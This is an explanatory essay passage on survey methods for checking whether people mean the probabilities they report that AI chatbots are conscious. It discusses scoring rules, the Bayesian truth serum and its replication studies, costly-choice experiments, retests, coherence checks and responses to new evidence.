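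| Report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between r and x. This person would then expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 20% and only 0.20 by reporting 0%, so they would do better to report no chance of rain than to report what they believe.

A forecaster can be paid the next day, when the outcome is known, but nobody can look up whether ChatGPT is conscious. A researcher could promise to pay according to an expert panel's verdict in 2040, but this would change the question to what the panel will say. Ben, whose credence that ChatGPT is conscious is 10%, might see only a 2% chance that the panel would declare it conscious, and he would then expect to earn the most by reporting 2%.

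### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Under this method, the Bayesian truth serum, people answer a question and also predict what percentage of respondents will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

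The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. People also earn points for predicting accurately, which gives them a reason to take the predictions seriously.

Suppose 100 people answer the question "Is there at least a 10% chance that ChatGPT is conscious?" Forty think so, and they predict that 50% of people will say yes. The other 60 think not, and they predict that 25% will say yes. If everyone answers honestly, 40% say yes, but the geometric mean of the predictions is 33%. A "yes" answer therefore scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.33), or about 0.19. A "no" answer scores about −0.06, because 60% say no and the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 64%.

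The people who said no were honest and still lost. What matters for honesty is the score they expected when they answered:

| Real opinion | Expected share saying yes | Expected mean prediction of yes | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 35% | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| No | 25% | 30% | −0.17 | 0.10 |

Someone who thinks the answer is yes expects half of the sample to agree, but expects doubters to guess a lower share, which would pull the mean prediction below half. They therefore expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who thinks the answer is no expects the same of "no", so both expect to do best by telling the truth. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the method with a similar example about people who exaggerate their tax deductions.

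The argument only works if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. There is plenty of evidence that they do, but the proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population and updates them by Bayes' rule. If so, people with the same opinion should make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that these people's predictions vary a lot in practice, and that people probably don't form beliefs about the population before considering their own opinion. They also point out that honesty is only one of the game's equilibria, so there are other patterns of answers where nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answers.

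In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, people overestimated the probabilities that others gave for conscious AI by 2034. If people make the same mistake when they predict others' answers for the truth serum, low answers will tend to be more common than predicted, and the truth serum rewards such answers. A respondent who knew this could expect to earn more by reporting 20% when they believed 50%.

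### Does the truth serum work in practice?

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were fake. The researchers told some participants that the method rewards honesty and that the top-scoring third would each earn $25. These participants claimed to recognise about as many real items as the control group, but fewer fakes. This difference was larger when the researchers also offered everyone 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise, which gave people a reason to lie.

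Two later studies were less encouraging. Both were registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, used seven rating-scale questions from philosophy and psychology, on subjects such as free choice, torture and the nature of truth. These are closer to a question about machine consciousness than a list of names is. The researchers found no significant difference between people paid using the truth serum and people paid only a fee for finishing, although they don't rule out a small effect. They also found weak evidence that having to predict other people's answers changes a person's own.

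In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten statements that might be embarrassing to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the truth serum to increase agreement, but it reduced it. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25 in the control group and about 23 in the two truth-serum groups. People who knew researchers would score their honesty may have tried harder to look good, or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing.

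The method is also hard to explain to ordinary respondents. Researchers usually leave out the formula and say only that an algorithm from MIT can detect truthful answers, which people have to take on trust. In one group that Neville and Williams studied, 24% of people couldn't correctly say what share of participants would get a bonus. A percent-chance question makes the task harder, because the researcher has to divide the scale into bands and ask people to predict the share of answers in each.

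Even a perfect truth serum would be of limited use here. It could lead a polite respondent to replace an insincere 5% with an honest 0%, but it can't give a credence to someone who has none. Noor answered honestly both times, but the answer depended on what came to mind.

### Why inaction proves little

Another test is whether people act as their credences would lead us to expect. But someone who gives ChatGPT a 5% chance of being conscious and does nothing to protect it may still be reporting their real credence.

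That conclusion doesn't account for how confident people want to be before they act. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident before granting an AI system any moral consideration, and the median AI researcher wanted to be 65% confident. So someone who sincerely thinks the probability is 5% and has a typical threshold should do nothing.

A threshold also indicates how a person weighs the two possible mistakes. If someone reads the confidence slider as a probability and wants to keep the expected harm low, their threshold t satisfies

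t ÷ (1 − t) = harm of caring for a system that feels nothing ÷ harm of neglecting one that feels

A threshold of 67% gives a ratio of about 2, so this person treats misplaced care as about twice as bad as neglect. The threshold of 1 in 1,000 that Sebo and Long propose for severe harms gives a ratio of 1 to 999, which means neglect is 999 times as bad as misplaced care. Two people with the same credence can therefore act very differently even if both are sincere.

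Thresholds vary widely between people, with a standard deviation of 30 points among the public and 27 among the researchers, so a study of protective behaviour needs to ask each person for both their credence and their threshold. Petra treats Claude as conscious even though her credence is only 5%. Ben's credence about ChatGPT is 10%, but if his threshold is 67%, he won't act to protect it. A researcher who looked only at their behaviour would wrongly conclude that Petra's credence was higher than Ben's.

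Even people who are certain that an AI system is conscious might do little to protect it. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Respondents were still divided over whether its welfare should be protected for its own sake, and support for protecting such systems was closer to the level for businesses than to the level for animals. Someone who doesn't protect a chatbot may therefore care little about machines, rather than doubt that it is conscious.

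Support for precautions is also poor evidence of a high credence. In the same survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now, although the public's median credence that conscious AI already existed was 5%. The statement didn't specify the risks, so many people may have wanted safeguards to protect humans.

### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto and colleagues compared ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness with how often people followed advice attributed to it. In the country quiz described earlier, respondents could change each answer after seeing what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice. That choice differed from the respondent's first answer on 39% of questions, and respondents switched on 58% of those.

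The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was slightly negative, at −0.10, although it should have been positive if people who see consciousness in ChatGPT rely on it more. The negative correlation was just statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.043), but the Bayesian analysis did not favour it over no correlation. The data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one, which is strong evidence against a positive correlation.

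Other ratings predicted switching better. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher took its advice more often, while people who rated its capacity for experience higher took it somewhat less often. This fits the distinction people draw between thinking and feeling. An adviser needs knowledge, not the capacity for joy or guilt, to say whether Colombia has more people than Germany.

Stated trust, by contrast, had a correlation with consciousness ratings of 0.25 for ChatGPT's advice in general and 0.11 for its advice on the quiz. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people may express trust in a system but act more cautiously. A general liking for ChatGPT, or a habit of choosing high numbers on rating scales, could raise both consciousness ratings and stated trust without making anyone follow its advice on populations.

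The quiz can't show whether people mean their consciousness ratings, because someone who sincerely believes ChatGPT is conscious and someone who is only pretending to believe it have the same reason to take or ignore its advice. People trust calculators without thinking they feel anything, and most are sure that dogs are conscious but wouldn't rely on them to answer factual questions, such as what the population of Colombia is.

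The advice was also fairly poor. It was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the respondents' own first choices. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. Testing whether people take that kind of advice would be more relevant to consciousness, but still indirect, since people can take relationship advice from things they don't think are conscious, such as novels.

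### Costly choices on a model's behalf

A better test would use a choice that makes sense only if the model might feel something. *Moral Concern for AI* introduces one that comes close, the AI Harm Game, in which 498 people in the United States played three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, they could earn a small bonus by harming the model, which would then vividly simulate suffering. If they declined the bonus, the model thanked them.

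Participants were generally sceptical that AI systems can suffer, but on average they harmed the model in only 1.4 of the three rounds, giving up the bonus slightly more than half of the time. They also became less willing to harm it in later rounds.

This could mean that people believe more than they admit, but there are at least two other explanations. Someone who sincerely reports a 2% chance that GPT-4o can suffer might reasonably give up a small bonus to avoid harming it. People may also dislike reading descriptions of agony, whatever their source, just as many would pay a few cents to avoid a distressing scene in a novel. Women, older participants and people who scored lower on selfishness and psychopathy were more reluctant to harm the model, which suggests that the game partly measures personality.

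Researchers could separate these explanations by letting participants spend part of their payment to stop a model from processing a set of abusive messages, after telling them that they would never see the messages or the replies. The choice should be anonymous, so that nobody pays just to impress the researchers. A second group could make the same choice about a simple program that selects replies from a fixed list. If people paid as much to stop the program, their payments would have little to do with how likely they think it is that language models are conscious.

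The amount people pay could then be compared with their stated credence. For someone who weighs expected harm,

amount paid ≈ chance that the model can suffer × amount they would pay if they were sure

Suppose Ben gives the model a 5% chance of being able to suffer and would pay $10 to spare a model that certainly could. He should then pay about 50 cents to spare this one. If he pays $8, he probably has some reason other than his credence. If he pays nothing, he may not mean the 5%, or he may ignore risks below some threshold. Asking him for his threshold beforehand would help to distinguish these two explanations.

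Some researchers ask for moral opinions instead of offering choices that require people to give something up. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes experiments on a fictional assistant called Corion, in which participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Participants give up nothing by agreeing, so researchers can't tell from the ratings whether they believe the statements or are being polite.

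Peters notes that studies of consciousness attribution have relied on self-report, and suggests using reaction-time tests to look for attitudes that people can't or won't state. But someone may be quick to pair chatbots with awareness only because they have read many headlines about conscious chatbots. Such a test also can't distinguish a credence of 2% from one of 20%.

### Asking the same people again

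A much simpler test is to ask the same people the same percent-chance question again a few weeks later. People who hold the probabilities they report should give similar answers both times, unless they learned something important in between.

Colombatto and colleagues call for studies that follow the same participants over time. Participants in the Replika experiment described earlier rated the same statements three times, but they rated their agreement rather than giving probabilities. They were also using the chatbot throughout, so any change in their ratings could reflect a real change of mind.

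A retest of 200 people would be large enough to distinguish mostly unstable answers from mostly stable ones. The standard error of the correlation between the two sets of answers would be about 0.07 if the true correlation is 0.2, and about 0.03 if it is 0.8. The main difficulty is that people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Researchers could put the question in the middle of a long survey on other subjects, and wait long enough for people to forget their answer but not so long that the news changes their minds.

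Stable answers still wouldn't prove belief. A Replika fan might say 100% every time out of loyalty, and so answer more consistently than someone who sincerely hovers between 5% and 15%. Someone who always takes "conscious" to mean "responds to its surroundings" would also answer consistently. To detect answers meant to please an audience, researchers could ask the same people twice, once through a Replika fan forum and once in an unrelated survey about technology. A fan who answers 100% in the forum and 5% in the survey is probably performing for the audience in at least one of them, although an in-between belief like Rosa's could produce the same pattern.

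### Checking that the numbers fit together

Credences have to obey the rules of probability, so researchers can also look for contradictions within a single survey. For example, a person's answers should satisfy

chance for ChatGPT ≤ chance for any language model ≤ chance for any AI system

Someone who guesses three different numbers at random will put them in the permitted order one time in six. Adding a fourth question, about whether conscious AI is possible in principle, reduces this to one in 24. Researchers should spread the questions through the survey, since people who see them together can easily adjust their answers to fit. They should also report separately on people who answer 0% every time, because those answers can't violate that order.

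The survey by Dreksler and colleagues allows a related check. If an AI system with subjective experience exists in 2100, it is false that one will never exist, so a person's probabilities for those two claims can't add up to more than 100%. If everyone in a group meets this limit, the group's means will too. The public's means were 58% and 37%, for a total of 95%, and the AI researchers' means were 61% and 29%, for a total of 90%. Both totals are within the limit.

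This is only weak evidence that the individuals were coherent, because one person who answers 90% to both questions can be offset by another who answers 10% to both. Anyone with the individual answers could count the contradictions. Some are already known, such as those of the AI researchers who saw no possibility of AI suffering but still gave it a probability above zero.

Someone may rate ChatGPT as more likely to be conscious than "any AI system" without being confused about consciousness. ChatGPT is familiar and "any AI system" is vague, so the first may seem more plausible. For comparison, researchers could ask for the chance that Brazil will win the next World Cup and the chance that any South American team will. Someone who gives Brazil the higher chance has trouble with probabilities in general.

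Checking whether a person's answers are consistent may be more useful for detecting pretence. Suppose a man says there is a 100% chance that his Replika companion is conscious and, 20 questions later, a 10% chance that any AI system is. The second question doesn't mention his companion, so he may answer it without pretending. The contradiction would suggest that he was pretending when he gave the first number, or that he holds two views he has never compared.

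Researchers can also check whether a person's overall credence agrees with the one implied by their other answers. For example, Ben's views about theories of consciousness and about ChatGPT's computations implied an overall credence of 10%. If he answered 60%, either that number or one of his other answers would not reflect what he thinks. Researchers can't expect an exact match, since most people don't multiply these probabilities in their heads.

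### Responding to evidence

Credences should also change with evidence, and change more when the person thinks the evidence is stronger. To test this, researchers could ask for a person's credence that ChatGPT is conscious, then ask how likely a particular finding would be if it were conscious and if it were not. Suppose Ben's credence is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and he says the finding would be three times as likely if ChatGPT were conscious. If he then learns of the finding, his odds should rise to 3 to 9, which is a credence of 25%.

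Even fairly strong evidence should move a small credence by only a few percentage points, for example from 1% to about 3%. A researcher who expected every sincere person to move by the same number of points would wrongly conclude that someone who moved this little was ignoring the evidence. Someone who first answers 0% and then moves to 5% probably didn't mean a literal 0%, because no evidence could raise it.

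People have to be able to interpret the evidence. In the country quiz, some respondents got more accurate advice than others by chance, but this made almost no difference to how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was. The correlation was 0.06 among those who gave their ratings afterwards. Respondents also accepted advice about as often in the second half of the quiz as in the first. Colombatto and colleagues never told them which answers were right, so they had little basis for judging how accurate the advice was.

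Descriptions of fictional systems are also a poor way to test whether credences respond to evidence. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* measures how describing a fictional AI, Corion, as autonomous affects people's ratings of its sentience. Respondents may be filling in the details of a character without changing their minds about any real chatbot.

Researchers could, for example, tell people that companies train chatbots on how to talk about themselves. This should lower the credence of someone like Sami, who relied on what the chatbot said about its feelings, but not of someone who never gave its statements any weight. Researchers would therefore need to ask people beforehand why they gave their answers.

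People may also change their reported probability because they think the researchers want them to. To check for this, researchers could randomly give some people evidence for consciousness, some people evidence against it, and the rest an irrelevant fact, such as where a company keeps its servers. People who respond to evidence should raise their probability in the first group, lower it in the second, and leave it unchanged in the third. People trying to please the researchers might also adjust their answers to match the evidence, so the researchers should include arguments that sound impressive but are plainly weak. Someone who changes their answer as much for a weak argument as for a strong one is probably trying to please the researchers.

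None of these tests is enough alone, because each has at least one result that could come from either a sincere person or a confused or pretending one. The predictions in the table are tendencies, and they assume that people have time to think and that nobody else sees their answers unless the test requires an audience.

| Test | Uncertain belief | Confusion or guessing | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
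| Truth serum | Answer stays the same | Answer may be more careful, but still unsettled | Answer moves towards the private credence, if the person trusts the payment |
| Protective action | Usually only when the credence exceeds the person's own threshold | Little relation to the number given | More likely in front of the intended audience |
| Taking factual advice | Depends on ChatGPT's perceived knowledge | The same | The same |
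| Costly private choice | Amount paid tends to rise with credence | Little relation to the number given | Amount paid fits the private credence, not the stated one |
| Retest | Similar number unless the person has learned something | Large changes if guessing, but few if the person steadily misreads the question | Similar number for the same audience, often a different one for another |
| Coherence | Few large contradictions | Many contradictions, unless the misreading is consistent | High number for a favourite chatbot and a lower one for AI in general |
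| New evidence | Moves in the right direction, and further for stronger evidence | Moves erratically, or in response to irrelevant facts | A fan barely moves, while a polite person moves towards whatever seems expected |
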